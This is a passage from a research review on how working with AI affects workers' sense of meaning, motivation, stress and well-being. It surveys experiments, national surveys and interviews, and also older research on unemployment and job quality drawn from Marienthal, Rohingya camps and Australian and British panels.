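People felt less in control while they used AI, and regained that feeling when they returned to working alone, just as their motivation fell. This fits poorly with self-determination theory, which predicts that more autonomy should bring more motivation. Wu and colleagues argue that motivation fell because AI removes the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the parts that make it stimulating. But that would better explain a lack of interest during the task with AI than during the next one, when people did all the demanding parts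 themselves.

A simpler explanation is contrast. Writing an email from scratch feels slow just after a chatbot has produced one in seconds, and the result may look clumsy beside it. Yin's experiment supports this. Everyone wrote the second text unaided, and people who had pasted in AI output for the first were 21 percent less satisfied with the second than those who had written both themselves. Satisfaction fell less among people who had used AI on their own ideas. Yin suggests that pasting makes people reluctant to do the work by hand and shows them how easily AI could replace them.

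These two accounts have different consequences. If the trouble is contrast, it will hurt most in jobs where people keep switching between working with AI and without it, such as a claims office where AI drafts the ordinary letters and the clerk writes the difficult ones. It would fade as AI took over the difficult ones too. If the trouble is doubt about one's own ability, it might not fade. In Yin's experiment, the people who pasted still felt less confident and found the work less meaningful after the second text. Penn State reports this as a sign that returning to unaided work does not easily undo the damage. But the second text came only minutes after the first, in a session of 20 to 30 minutes, so the experiment does not show whether the doubt would have lasted until the next day.

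Wu and colleagues advise managers to schedule demanding solo work first and AI-assisted work later in the day. This makes sense if the problem is the contrast between the two, and it takes little effort. But it only works if someone can choose the order of the tasks. In many call centres, software assigns the calls, so agents can't choose to take the hard ones first.

### The same slogans under two labels

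When someone approves a story written by AI instead of writing one, her task changes and the author becomes a machine. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, separated these two changes by giving everyone the same small job and varying only what they believed about the author. They ran the experiment within nationally representative surveys of 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people.

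Respondents read that many people drink too little water, and that respondents could help choose a slogan for a public campaign. They rated how meaningful this task seemed from 1 to 7, scored three slogans for creativity and persuasiveness, and then rated the meaning of the task again. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI-powered marketing software had. At the end, respondents could suggest a slogan of their own.

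| Effect of the AI label | United States | Netherlands | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task meaning, in points out of 7 | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| People per hundred who offered a slogan | −0.5 | −4.4 | −3.4 |

The AI label reduced task meaning by about 0.07 standard deviations when Nikolova and colleagues pooled the two countries, but in either country alone the loss could have been chance. It was also small compared with the general fall in meaning after people did the task. The task evidently disappointed people whoever had written the slogans. Dutch respondents who believed a professional had written the three slogans found scoring them 0.47 points less meaningful afterwards than before, roughly five times the loss from the AI label.

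About 28 percent of people who thought a professional had written the original slogans offered one of their own, compared with about 24 percent of those who thought AI had written them. Before rounding, the AI label reduced the share by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers report this as a 13 percent fall, because 3.4 is about 13 percent of the 26 percent who offered a slogan overall. Both figures are correct, but the 13 percent figure makes it easier to forget that most people didn't offer a slogan with either label.

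Nearly all of this comes from the Dutch respondents. The American figure is close to zero, although the gap between the countries was small enough to be chance. Familiarity with AI might explain some of the gap. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, 43 percent of American workers and 36 percent of Dutch workers use AI at work, but that difference is too small to be strong evidence for this explanation.

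It is also unclear why the label put people off. They may have felt that human ideas were no longer needed, which is the explanation most closely related to meaning. But respondents also rated the slogans lower when they believed AI had written them, and may have taken the campaign less seriously because it used AI. If they thought the organisation hadn't made the effort to hire a writer, they may have been less willing to write for it unpaid.

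Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured effort differently and got a different result. They gave 654 people the opening of a short story by GPT-4, told half of them that a human had written it, and asked how much they would pay or work to read the rest. People thought less of the story when they believed an AI had written it, but they were just as willing to pay and work for the ending, including the 36 percent who said they valued human writing more.

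Some participants, all of whom had agreed to work for the ending, then transcribed text for a minute. Nikolova and colleagues report that those who had seen the AI label typed about 19 percent more words. The label could have affected who agreed to work, leaving keener typists in one condition. Overall willingness to work did not differ between the labels, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Participants also typed to get something they wanted, whereas writing a slogan meant offering an idea of their own without a reward. An AI label could easily make people less inclined to offer ideas without affecting how hard they work for a reward.

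### Imagined jobs

Several researchers have asked people to imagine working with AI and generally found larger losses. Nikolova and colleagues summarise three such studies. In the earliest, Sadeghian and Hassenzahl (2022) had 104 people imagine organising a large company meeting with either a human colleague or an AI system. Work with the AI seemed less meaningful and motivating, and people tended to see the AI as a tool or a subordinate, not as a teammate. This was true whether they imagined preparing the content or handling the routine arrangements.

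Sadeghian and colleagues (2024) compared ways of working with AI and found that people expected a job to be more meaningful if they worked with the AI directly, took part in decisions and remained accountable for the outcome than if they only supervised or monitored it. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* describes the same pattern across supervisory, advisory and interactive arrangements. Accountability can also be a burden, and it presumably makes work more meaningful only when people have a say in the decision.

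Zhang and Amos (2026) interviewed digital artists and then described the artists' ways of working to about 700 people in three experiments. In one way of working, the artist writes instructions and the AI makes the picture. In another, the AI makes a picture and the artist repairs it. Both seemed less meaningful to participants than making the picture without AI, because they expected less autonomy and less use of their skills. The loss of meaning was greatest among those who value work for its own sake.

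This seems to conflict with Yin's finding that people who worked with AI on their own ideas found the task as meaningful as people who wrote alone. One difference is that Yin's participants started with ideas and used AI to improve them, whereas someone who types an instruction and receives a finished picture contributes much less. People also can't imagine a job very accurately. They can foresee using less skill but may not think of the relief of finishing early, which Yin's and Noy and Zhang's participants felt. People's answers about imagined jobs probably reflect what they believe good work should be like, and that belief may influence which jobs they accept even if it predicts poorly how they will feel doing them.

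### Short sessions and older models

The longest of these sessions lasted under two hours. Researchers who followed up with people later, as Noy and Zhang did, had to rely on those people's own reports of how much they had used AI in between. The experiments are therefore good evidence of how people first respond to a way of working, but weak evidence of how they respond after doing it many times. The enjoyment that people felt after pasting in an answer could fade with the novelty. The lost sense of ownership could fade too, if people stop expecting a routine email to be theirs, just as people who draft letters for a manager's signature get used to the manager getting the credit.

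The models are also old. Noy and Zhang's participants and Hosanagar and Ahn's students all used versions of GPT-3.5, which wrote competent but rather generic prose. Hosanagar and Ahn expect quality and speed to change as models improve, but they think the differences in satisfaction will last because these reflect people's basic wish to exercise judgement and feel they have made something.

A better model would probably remove some of the approve-only group's dissatisfaction, since many of their complaints were about the writing, which was flat and wandered away from what the student had wanted. It would not give the student any more control, though, and it would leave the student less to correct. In 2023, Noy and Zhang's participants already added nothing to the AI's drafts that graders could detect, on tasks that called for no special knowledge of a company or its customers. Three years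 later, AI agents can often look up such knowledge, so fewer workers can tell themselves that the draft would have been wrong without them.

### Approving as a kind of work

A student who could only approve or reject a story was doing almost entirely externally specified work. The researchers had set the task and the method, and the AI supplied the content. Rejecting a draft did little to help the student get the story they wanted, because they could only wait to see whether the next one was any better.

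The slogan experiment suggests that the loss of meaning comes mostly from being limited to approving work, rather than from the use of AI. Respondents who judged slogans had the same limited role whether a professional or AI had written them, and how meaningful they found it differed by only 0.07 standard deviations. Yin and her colleagues compared people who wrote with people who didn't, and the losses they found would perhaps have been nearly as large if the pasted text had come from a colleague. Neither they nor Hosanagar and Ahn included a group that approved or copied a human ghostwriter's work, which would settle the question. If approving is the main cause, telling staff that AI merely assists them will achieve little, but letting them plan the letter themselves again might achieve a good deal.

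The experiments also concern tasks that people had some reason to enjoy or take pride in, such as stories, slogans and press releases. Hosanagar and Ahn say that having people approve AI's work may suit routine, repetitive tasks that give no satisfaction anyway. An insurance clerk who used to copy names and dates from a form into a standard letter would lose almost nothing if AI did the copying and she glanced over the result. But a clerk who used to work out how to tell a widow that her claim had failed would lose the part of the job that needed her if AI wrote that letter. An insurer could easily introduce both changes with the same software.

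Approving drafts is also repetitive, and the experiments don't show how that repetition affects people. The students approved one story and the survey respondents scored three slogans, whereas a clerk would approve letters all day, nearly all of them fine. As the drafts improve, she will find fewer mistakes, so the work will become duller and it will be harder to stay alert for those that remain.

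## Surveys and interviews with workers who use AI

Unlike the experiments, surveys can reach people who use AI in jobs they depend on. But in a survey, researchers don't decide who gets the software, and most people who have it still use it for only a small part of the week.

### Germany before chatbots

The longest record is a German panel that ran from 2000 to 2020, which Giuntella, König and Stella (2025) used in *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers*. They scored each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how far AI could do or change its tasks, and compared workers in exposed occupations with the rest before and after AI became widely available. The two groups' well-being and health had followed similar paths beforehand, so a later gap would have pointed to AI. They found no sizeable gap in job satisfaction, life satisfaction or mental health. Health improved a little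 in the exposed occupations, especially among less-educated workers, perhaps because their jobs had become less physically demanding.

When Giuntella and colleagues used people's own reports of working with AI instead of occupation scores, users had slightly lower well-being than non-users. An occupation score doesn't depend on who chooses to use AI, but it treats everyone in the occupation as a user. If three in ten people in an exposed occupation used AI and each lost 0.2 standard deviations of well-being, the occupation's average would fall by only 0.06, which a survey could easily miss. People's own reports separate users from non-users, but the users may have been less happy before they started.

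Koch and Lodefalk (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Stress*, found that German employees who worked with AI or robots reported less stress than others. Their surveys date from 2012 and 2018, so neither German study covers software that writes letters. Both studies are better evidence about the machines that sorted, inspected and forecast in the 2010s, which the robot studies had already suggested could make work physically safer.

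### Finland in 2023

Statistics Finland asked a representative sample of 5,742 employees in 2023 whether their workplace used AI, such as chatbots, speech recognition or machine translation. Seventy-one percent said no, 19 percent said that the workplace used AI but they did not, and 9 percent worked with it themselves (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026, *AI and Worker Well-Being*). Only 1.7 percent, or 99 people, said it was totally true that AI was an essential part of their work.

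The survey measured job satisfaction with a single question and work engagement with three statements about enthusiasm for the work, happiness when deep in it, and feeling strong and vigorous on the job. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. It compares the first two groups with people in workplaces without AI, and the last group with everyone who did not use AI.

| Group | Satisfaction, unadjusted | Satisfaction, adjusted | Engagement, unadjusted | Engagement, adjusted |
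|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues use AI | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Uses AI personally | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| AI is essential to the work | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.36 |

After adjustment for occupation, education, industry, health, remote work and other characteristics, most of the advantage in job satisfaction disappears, and what is left could be chance. Bryson and colleagues warn that they may have had too few AI users to detect a real link. For people who used AI personally, the margin of error runs from a loss of 0.04 standard deviations to a gain of 0.17, so a large average harm to satisfaction is unlikely, but a modest benefit is quite possible.

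The link with engagement is firmer, at least for people who used AI personally and especially for those who called it essential. AI may take over dull chores and leave more absorbing work, but it may equally be that keen employees are the first to try new software. Bryson and colleagues found that users' earnings and employment in earlier years could not explain the link. Adjusting for supportive managers, good colleagues and chances to develop weakened it slightly. But none of these adjustments covers how much say people have over their work, which could easily explain both why someone is enthusiastic and why they were free to take up AI.

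### More engaged and more stressed

Dang and Huynh (2026) also used Finnish survey data in *AI and Stress* and found that AI use raised the share of workers reporting stress by 4.4 percentage points. They describe this as a 25.6 percent increase, which implies that about 17 in 100 comparable non-users reported stress, compared with about 22 in 100 users. The increase was mainly among men, union members, employees of medium-sized workplaces and people who did not supervise anyone.

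Their method is propensity score matching, which differs from the ordinary adjustment used for the table. It estimates how likely each person is to use AI, given their job and background, and compares each user with non-users who had a similar likelihood. For example, a data analyst who uses AI is compared mainly with people who were about as likely to use it, and very little with bus drivers. Matching therefore relies less on the assumption that one equation fits every kind of worker. But like ordinary adjustment, it cannot account for anything the survey left out, such as a tight deadline that led someone to try AI.

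The choice of outcome probably matters more. Someone can be satisfied with a job and still find it stressful. Dang and Huynh attribute the extra stress to heavier work, since users did more unpaid work and were more intensely absorbed in what they did, while their job insecurity did not change. Intense absorption is close to what Bryson and colleagues counted as engagement, so the two studies may be describing the same experience under different names. In Karasek's terms, AI users may have active jobs, which are demanding but give people a lot of control, and some people take work home from such jobs.

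Workers seem less inclined to blame AI. In a survey of members by SAK, a confederation of Finnish trade unions, a quarter used AI at work, and its reported effects on stress and the pace of work were more often positive than negative. Members were still wary, with 21 percent in favour of greater use and 28 percent against. Workers who say AI has made their job easier are comparing it with their memory of the job before, and may not connect extra unpaid hours with the software that let them take on more cases.

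### Fear of replacement

Finland's survey also asked whether people saw a threat of technology replacing their work in the near future. The share who did was 7.9 percent in 2018 and 7.8 percent in 2023, even though ChatGPT had come out in between. Interviewers asked the question face to face in 2018, while people answered online in 2023. People tend to admit worries more readily online, so the change of method could have masked a small fall in worry.

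The average also combines groups with very different rates. Among people who used AI, 15.5 percent reported the fear, compared with 13.0 percent of those whose colleagues used it and 5.4 percent of those in workplaces without it. The average was low because most Finnish employees were in workplaces without AI. If the three rates stayed the same while AI spread until 40 percent of employees used it and only 30 percent worked somewhere without it, the average would rise to nearly 12 percent. This isn't a forecast, because the first jobs to get AI may have been the ones that technology threatened most anyway. Still, the steady average in 2023 is weak evidence of how people will feel once AI is common.

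Bryson and colleagues then used official records to follow the people who had answered in 2018. Up to 2023, those who had feared replacement were no more likely than others to change occupation, return to education or lose their job. The one exception was a difference in unemployment in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Still, people who saw a threat were less satisfied with their jobs, whether or not they used AI. People who used AI and saw no threat in it fared best. Bryson and colleagues suggest that Finland's strong unions, high levels of trust and generous safety net may have calmed people's reactions, but a study of one country cannot test that.

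### Who gets AI first

Finnish managers, professionals, people with doctorates and people trained in information technology were the most likely to use AI. Service, construction and transport workers were far less likely to use it. Comparing users with non-users therefore mostly means comparing people in good jobs with people in worse ones, which explains why the Finnish figures shrank so much after adjustment.

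Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked American workers about AI use in individual tasks. In four rounds of a national survey between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from the O*NET database, and asked which ones they did and which of those they used generative AI for. More than 20 percent of workers used it in four out of five occupations, but the share passed 70 percent in only one occupation in six, and it did not reach 70 percent for any single task.

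Researchers had predicted that clerical and administrative workers would use AI heavily, because so many of their tasks involve text and records, but these workers used it less than predicted. Bick and colleagues suggest that some lack the technical skills and that rules on privacy and compliance limit others' use. An insurance clerk who handles medical records is one example of a worker limited by such rules. People in jobs with a lot of autonomy used AI more than predicted, probably because they faced fewer rules and had more to gain from getting more done.

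Workers who already had more autonomy got AI first, which makes it hard to tell whether AI increases autonomy. The same problem affects meaningfulness, which tends to be higher where people have autonomy. Adjusting for occupation removes only part of the problem, because for most tasks some people use AI while others doing nearly identical work don't. Those who have learned to use AI for one task also tend to use it for others. Curiosity and confidence probably explain some of these differences, and most surveys don't measure either.

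### Harmless AI or little AI

A finding of no effect on satisfaction could mean that AI does people no harm, or that they hardly use it. *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, reports usage figures from the same American survey. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2 percent of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the past week, up from 28.2 percent in late 2024. But AI assisted only 6.3 percent of all working hours, up from 4.1 percent. If users work about as long as everyone else, AI assisted about 16 percent of their hours, or between six and seven hours of a forty-hour week.

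Polls that ask about any use make AI look more widespread. According to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), Gallup found that 52 percent of American workers used AI in their jobs in the same quarter, but only 15 percent used it daily. Finance and insurance are above the average. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* puts the share of assisted hours there at 9.7 percent, down from 11.0 percent a quarter earlier, which suggests that the figure for a single industry varies considerably.

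Workers use AI for so few hours that surveys could miss a real effect. Suppose AI made every assisted hour better by half a standard deviation, about as much as enjoyment rose among Noy and Zhang's participants, and changed nothing else. A typical user's week would improve by only about 0.08 standard deviations. The Finnish estimate for personal users had a margin of error of roughly 0.1 in either direction, too wide to reliably detect a gain or loss of that size. Finns in 2023 may well have used AI for even fewer hours than Americans in 2026.

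The null results therefore mostly concern small amounts of AI use. They are evidence against the fear that the mere presence of AI in a workplace demoralises people, since Finns whose colleagues used it were no less satisfied. We can't infer from them what happens when AI takes over half of someone's tasks. The closest evidence on that comes from the 99 people who called AI essential to their work. They were doing well, but they were a small, unusual group who had probably chosen such work.

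Opposite effects could also cancel out in a survey that records only whether someone uses AI, because it groups together people who use it differently. In the experiments, people who pasted in AI's answers felt less ownership of their work, while those who used AI on their own ideas did not.

### Leading questions and small samples

Workers give more positive answers when asked directly how AI has affected them. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Nakavachara, 2025) uses an OECD survey from early 2022 of finance and manufacturing workers in seven countries, all in companies that had adopted AI. AI users were more likely than non-users to say that AI had improved job enjoyment (by 21 percentage points), mental health (13 points), and physical health and safety (9 points).

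However, the two groups answered different questions. Users said how AI had changed their own enjoyment, while non-users had to guess how it had changed the enjoyment of workers in their company. Nakavachara also combined "worsened", "no effect" and "don't know" into one category, which can hide harm. For example, 60 percent of users might say that AI had improved enjoyment and 25 percent that it had worsened it, compared with 40 and 5 percent of non-users. Users would then be 20 points ahead on improvement, but the share reporting improvement minus the share reporting worsening would be 35 points in both groups.

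*Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* (2026), a study of more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries, found that exposure to AI at work was weakly associated with lower well-being, mainly lower life satisfaction and financial security. Its measure of exposure combines AI systems with software that allocates tasks and tracks workers. The result may therefore be due more to being managed by software than to using it, and workers could easily feel differently about the two.

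Many other surveys cover a few hundred people who were easy to reach. *Workplace AI Usage, Intrinsic Motivation, and Job Burnout* (Wang and Li, 2026) is better than most because it surveyed the same 313 Chinese employees twice, a month apart. Those who used AI more at the start were slightly more burnt out and less intrinsically motivated a month later, after adjusting for their initial levels of burnout and motivation. AI use explained only about 1 percent of the variation in later burnout. It predicted emotional exhaustion too weakly to rule out chance, and was most strongly linked to a poorer view of one's own competence and accomplishments. This view is close to self-worth, and the finding resembles the doubts that people in Yin's experiment had about managing without AI.

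Burnout may also have led to more use of AI, although the evidence for this weakened when Wang and Li changed their statistical model. If tired people use AI more, a single survey will make it look as though AI tires people. This study carries less weight than the national ones because it sampled whoever was available, and everyone in the sample already used AI. It can compare heavy users with light ones, but it cannot show how people without AI would have felt, or whether a difference seen over a month lasts for years.

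### Which tasks AI reaches, and which ones people would give away

The average effect on a job depends on which tasks AI takes over. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, asked 202 American workers to rate tasks from their own occupations. The 171 tasks came from O*NET, and at least three workers who knew a task well rated it. The 33 questions covered, for example, whether the task felt pointless, left them free to decide how to do it, needed new ideas, or made them happy.

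Tasks that a patent-based score rated as more likely to be affected by AI also scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom. Examples include an art director sketching a basic layout and an actuary building probability tables for natural disasters. Less exposed tasks needed more emotional awareness, face-to-face contact and relationship building. This contradicts the forecast that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the more rewarding work. But exposure means only that AI could plausibly do a task or speed it up. The four widely used exposure scores that Bick and colleagues tested explained between 7 and 44 percent of the variation across tasks in how much people actually used AI.

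In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked workers what they would like AI to do. They measured how pointless a task seemed using a scale that draws on Graeber, with statements such as "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". When a task seemed one standard deviation more pointless, workers' wish to hand it over completely was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. Workers also thought that more pointless tasks would need less of their involvement. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, and recording vital signs less so.

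Workers would therefore hand pointless tasks to AI, but the exposure scores are higher for tasks they enjoy. Both findings come from the same 202 people rating the same 171 tasks, so neither independently confirms the other. They are compatible, because one concerns what people want and the other what AI could do. The hopeful forecast would come about if employers followed workers' wishes, but the other could come about if they automated whatever AI does best.

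Workers' wishes are not a perfect guide either. The tasks that seemed most pointless included processing loan applications and drafting legal documents, which matter a great deal to the person who needs the loan or the contract. People rated how pointless a task was and how much they wanted to be rid of it in the same sitting, which probably exaggerates the link between the two, as it does in the surveys of meaningful work.

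For pointless tasks, workers wanted AI that was fast, simple and decisive, and they cared less about explanations than for other tasks. This suggests that a clerk may be glad to let software fill in a form without explaining how, but will want reasons when it recommends turning down a claim. Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 software developers how they would design AI for the same tasks. Developers leaned towards polite, strict and imaginative systems, whereas workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Both groups wanted people to be able to challenge the system.

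### A language model standing in for workers

The finding on creativity, happiness and freedom is based on ratings by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, not directly on the answers of the 202 workers. Ranjit and colleagues had the model rate 10,131 tasks by answering the questions as if it were a worker in each occupation. They then compared 3,179 of the more exposed tasks with 2,349 of the less exposed ones.

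The first of three tests of the substitute measured how well raters agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Adding the model's ratings to the workers' raised agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. But adding the model's ratings after shuffling them at random among the tasks still raised agreement by 0.08, because any extra rater makes averages steadier. Only about a quarter of the improvement therefore came from how the model rated each particular task.

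The model's ratings typically differed from a worker's by 1.1 points on the five-point scale, only slightly more than the difference of about 1.0 between two workers. This is reassuring about the model, but when workers disagree by a whole point, three people's ratings are not much of a guide to any one task.

Finally, the researchers repeated the analysis with the workers' ratings alone. The results agreed on six of the seven features that separated exposed tasks from the rest, all except creativity. The claim that AI threatens creative tasks in particular therefore rests on GPT-4o's predictions of workers' ratings. The workers' own ratings support the findings on happiness, freedom and human contact, although they covered relatively few tasks with low exposure because the researchers had chosen tasks partly for being exposed.

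A consistent bias in GPT-4o's ratings would not cancel out over thousands of tasks, as random errors mostly would. Its training data includes many descriptions of design as fulfilling and record-keeping as dull. It rated one task, classifying and recording survey data for computer analysis, as routine, while a worker stressed the creative and moral judgement involved. If the model often underrates clerical work, its ratings will exaggerate the contrast between routine tasks and the creative ones that AI can now reach.

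### What people expect from AI

Interviews can show why someone expects to gain or lose from AI. For *AI in the Workplace*, Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026) interviewed 24 people for an hour each in early 2024 about their present job and a future in which they worked with an AI of their own choosing. Eight worked in information technology, eight were doctors, and eight worked in restaurants and bars. All the IT workers already used tools such as ChatGPT, while most of the others had little or no experience of AI at work.

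Few of the 24 workers worried about losing autonomy. Four of the doctors expected AI to make some decisions for them, but almost everyone else expected to have as much say as before. One restaurant worker expected more autonomy, because you can give a robot the jobs you don't want without offending a colleague. More of the workers worried about recognition, and ten expected less credit for their work. A doctor explained that colleagues respect someone who remembers a small detail about a patient that others have missed. If AI reminds every doctor of that detail, patients benefit but the respect disappears. This is an example of what Danaher and Nyholm call the achievement gap.

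All eight restaurant workers thought that people would respect them more for being able to work with AI, but four also expected their routine tasks to become duller, and five expected less contact with colleagues. Workers could therefore become prouder of their jobs while the work gets worse.

Five of the eight IT workers and six of the eight doctors expected no change in social image, but Ghosh and colleagues summarise both groups as expecting a decline. They recorded a decline whenever a group's answers split between no change and decline, reasoning that even a few answers of decline show a risk. Their counts are more useful than their summary arrows, but groups of eight are too small to show how common these expectations are.

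One IT worker complained that "AI is forcing us to move in one particular direction", a concern the large surveys leave out. He thought people who aren't interested in AI could no longer stay in the industry. He might well enjoy his daily tasks and have plenty of say in how he does them, and still feel that someone else has chosen the purpose of his career.

### Inside companies

*Humans in the Loop* describes differences between companies that also help explain why national averages show so little. The MIT study also says AI could make jobs better if employers provide screens that show what the system is doing, chances to learn and move up, and training in judgement as well as in the software. Pilots and utility operators have long supervised automated systems, so advice on how to do such work well already exists.

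The study does not measure whether workers are happier in companies that follow these recommendations. The advice on training may also be hard to follow where AI lets novices work like more experienced staff. A new claims clerk with such a tool can settle difficult cases in the first month, but may never handle the hundreds of ordinary ones from which older colleagues learned to notice when a case looks wrong. The employer would then need to set aside time for her to work through some cases herself, which would reduce the time the software saves.

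## What happens to people when the job goes

If scripts, quotas and repetition harm people, a claims clerk who loses her job to AI might be better off in some ways, but it isn't obvious that this would make up for losing her wage and the company of her coworkers.

### A town without its factory

Most people in Marienthal, a settlement in Lower Austria, worked at one factory until the factory closed in the Great Depression. The social psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied what unemployment did to the town and published their results in 1933. They used interviews, household budgets and time sheets, and measured how fast people walked down the main street.

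The unemployed had more free time but did less with it. Borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half, although the library had stopped charging for loans. Men walked slowly, stopped often, and could hardly say what they had done between one meal and the next. Women, whom the researchers described as unpaid rather than unemployed, walked faster because they still had households to run.

Jahoda later built a theory on these observations. She argued that, besides a wage, employment gives people a structure for their time, contact with others outside the family, a part in a shared purpose, a recognised place in society, and regular activity. Even an unpleasant job provides these, because an employer who needs someone at a desk at nine has to set a timetable. On this theory, Theo's schedule, fixed to the minute, did him some good even though it left him little autonomy.

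The British psychologist David Fryer later argued that poverty and an insecure future explain much of what Jahoda blamed on the loss of the job itself. Marienthal's families lived on relief payments far smaller than their old wages, and people who can't afford anything or plan ahead will also look listless. The study cannot separate the effects of poverty from those of losing the job, because the wage and the job disappeared together. Other research from the Depression has the same weakness. Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, cite a 1938 review of over 100 studies, which concluded that unemployment brought apathy and a loss of purpose and confidence.

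### The same money with and without the work

Separating the effects of a job from those of its wage requires giving people the wage without the job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in refugee camps in Bangladesh for *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*. Rohingya refugees there cannot legally take formal jobs, and limits on their movement keep most of them from informal work in nearby towns. As a result, many have nothing to do.

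The researchers randomly divided 745 men and women aged 18 to 45 into three groups. One group did simple paid work on a survey, another received a weekly payment of equal value without working, and the third served as a control. If a job mattered only for its pay, the first two groups should have fared equally well.

The workers' psychosocial well-being improved substantially more than that of people who received only cash. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone did not improve well-being, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings at the start. Sixty-six percent of the workers said they were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

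This is the best evidence for Jahoda's theory, and the work was externally directed, since the researchers decided what the refugees would do. But a camp is an extreme setting. Someone with no other way to fill the week may value survey work far more than a laid-off clerk with friends and other things to do would. The offer to work unpaid may also partly reflect gratitude, or hope that the researchers would hire again.

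The benefits were concentrated among men. This may be because women's household work already gave their days some structure, as Jahoda's team saw in Marienthal, but cultural expectations that men should earn would produce the same pattern.

### Guaranteed jobs in the same town

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began offering a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner helped design the programme so that they could evaluate it. They sorted the first 62 participants into pairs with similar age, education, health and work history, then randomly chose one of each pair to start four months before the other. Everyone had about eight weeks of training first. Taking a job was voluntary, and everyone offered one after the training accepted it.

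In February 2021 the early starters were at work and the others had just begun their training. The early starters' income averaged €1,280 a month, compared with €888 for the others. Kasy and Lehner also used a questionnaire based on Jahoda's theory, scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| | Early starters | Still waiting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
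| Social recognition | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Activity | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| Contact with others | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Shared purpose | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Time structure | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.05 |

The early starters did better on every measure, and the largest improvement was that they worried less about money. Time structure, whose loss made Marienthal famous, improved least, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. The people still waiting had just started a training course, which may have given their days some structure. Not everyone in the early group had a job yet, so Kasy and Lehner estimate that the effect of working was about twice as large as the differences between the groups.

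The answers come from only 21 early starters and 22 people still waiting. The statistical tests were also only for improvement, which makes a significant result easier to get. In a test for change in either direction, the gain on the whole questionnaire and the relief from financial strain would still be clear, but the gain in recognition would be borderline. Overall well-being improved, but symptoms of anxiety and depression didn't clearly change.

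Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of money, but this experiment can't because the jobs raised incomes. The jobs were also unusually good. A social enterprise employed most participants in carpentry, gardening, childcare and similar work, fitted the tasks and hours to each person's health and commitments, and took up projects that participants proposed, such as a furniture restoration workshop. The programme therefore can't test Jahoda's view that even unpleasant jobs supply what people need. It does suggest that people who have been out of work for years will take a decent job if offered one, and that the gains last, since Kasy and Lehner found little fading in later surveys.

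### Bad jobs and no job

Returning to work improves mental health on average. *Decent Work*, a review of psychological research, describes extensive evidence that mental health problems rise among people unemployed for six months or more and ease when they find work again. But this is an average over all jobs, and the worst ones may have a different effect.

Butterworth, Leach and colleagues followed 7,155 working-age Australians through seven rounds of a national survey in *The psychosocial quality of work determines whether employment has benefits for mental health* (2011). They rated jobs by control, demands and complexity, security, and whether workers thought their pay was fair, and measured mental health on a five-question scale scored out of 100. Unemployed people who moved into a high-quality job gained 3.3 points, those who moved into a poor-quality job lost 5.6, and those who stayed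 unemployed lost 1.0.

On these figures, a bad job did more harm than having no job. But workers rated their own jobs, so people who were becoming depressed for other reasons may have been more likely to rate theirs as poor.

Chandola and Zhang (2017), in *Re-employment, job quality, health and allostatic load biomarkers*, tried to get round this by measuring physical health as well as mood. Among British adults who were unemployed in 2009 or 2010, they compared those who later found work with those who did not. Nurses measured twelve signs of long-term stress, including blood pressure, cholesterol and inflammation. Each person's score was the number of signs on which they fell in the riskiest quarter.

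People who had moved into poor jobs scored 3.6 on average, those still unemployed 2.9, and those in good jobs 1.5. After adjusting for 17 characteristics, such as age, income and earlier health, Chandola and Zhang estimated that people in poor jobs scored about two-thirds higher than those still unemployed. People in poor jobs reported no better or worse mental health than the unemployed, so they may not yet have felt the harm.

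The estimate is fragile. Only 26 people in poor jobs had a complete score, very few for so many adjustments, and nobody had measured these signs while everyone was still unemployed. The definition of a poor job was also broad. It required two failings out of five, so a worker who had "some" influence over the job and felt tense about it "occasionally" could qualify. More than 40 percent of those who found work were in this category. If jobs that ordinary raised stress by two-thirds, working people in general would probably look much sicker than they do.

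Results from other countries vary. *Is Being Employed Always Better for Mental Wellbeing Than Being Unemployed?* found that low-quality jobs and unemployment were similarly linked to poor mental well-being. It contrasts this with an American study from the late 1990s, in which people in poor jobs fared somewhat better than the unemployed. One explanation is that American unemployment benefits are low, so people out of work there lose more income.

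A bad enough job seems likely to cancel the benefits of having one. Fewer studies support the stronger claim that such a job leaves people worse off than unemployment does. Neither claim means that closing a bad workplace would help its workers, since they would move from one harmful situation to another about as harmful and lose their wages as well.

### Leaving work and keeping the income

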